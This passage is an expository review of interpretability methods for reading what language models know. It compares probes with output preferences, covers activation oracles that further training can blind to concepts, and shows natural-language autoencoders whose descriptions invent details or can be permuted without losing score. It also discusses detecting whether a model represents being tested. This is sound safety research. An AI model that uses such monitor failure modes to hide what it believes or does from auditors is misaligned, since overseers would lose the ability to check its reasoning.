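Probes trained to detect whether a model treats a statement as true can suggest that it has knowledge it does not express. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares probes with a simpler measure: how strongly the model's output favours "yes" over "no". On a task with exact labels, this measure alone ranked valid answers above invalid ones with scores of 0.887 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect. A probe added 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters but only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. Most of the supposedly hidden knowledge was already in the output, and the models' threshold for answering "yes" was in the wrong place. This is encouraging for ordinary questions, but it isn't evidence about a reporter that has learned to say what people would believe, since that reporter's preference for "yes" would depend on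 what the camera shows.

An activation oracle is a language model trained on questions with known answers to answer questions about another model's activity. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that this skill carried over to seven kinds of classification task not included in training. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how further training can make an oracle unable to detect particular concepts. An auditor relying on such an oracle might conclude that a concept is absent because the oracle doesn't report it.

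The autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needs no known answers, so they could use it to study whether a model represents that it is being tested when it does not say so. Without known answers, they could not check the descriptions directly, so they varied things that ought to make a difference. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. This resembles our test of whether "pig" refers to the animal or its image. But the text of a more realistic test also looks less like a test, so these two comparisons do not fully separate a belief about being tested from a response to test-like text. The researchers also steered the model's activity directly, which separates the two better, provided the direction they steered in really was the belief.

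The descriptions also contain invented claims. Given a passage about Korean royal records, the verbaliser named a famous chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring points in the text were more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues established both patterns for claims about the text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether they also hold for claims about what the model believes.

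They point out that nothing in the training goal requires a description to have any connection in meaning with the activity it describes. They relied on a suitable starting point, for which another model had written summaries of texts, and on a penalty that discourages the verbaliser from drifting. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turned the point into a proof. Let V be the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, and let σ be any one-to-one rearrangement of all possible texts. Replace V with a verbaliser that applies σ to its description before writing it down, and R with a reconstructor that first undoes σ. Then

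(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but the texts may now mean something else. For example, σ could swap "the diamond is in the vault" with "the diamond is gone" and leave every other text alone. The new pair would then describe every theft with "the diamond is in the vault" and score just as well. This is Putnam's permutation of cats and cherries, applied to whole texts. Something similar can happen in practice. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an autoencoder with implausible descriptions. Its reconstruction score reached 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard version, but judges found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the standard version.

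Denamganaï also measured how much the descriptions help someone who takes them at face value. For 96 conversations with one open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 93 with another, Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote a true account of the conversation and eight false ones that differed in a detail or two. Judges then tried to pick out the true account. A score of 0 meant that a judge did no better than with a description of some other conversation, and 100 per cent meant a perfect ranking. A language model acting as judge scored 92 to 100 per cent when it read the conversation itself, but only 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma when it read the autoencoder's description. The descriptions were much better for identifying the conversation. They conveyed its subject but lost the kind of detail that separates a real diamond from a faked one.

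Reading the conversation could settle all of those questions. Denamganaï also tried a question that reading could not settle: whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple probe found this information in the activity of both models. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information. Denamganaï got the labels for training the probe by running each model again without the hint. To get such labels for undetectable thefts, the owner of the vault would already have to know where the diamond was.
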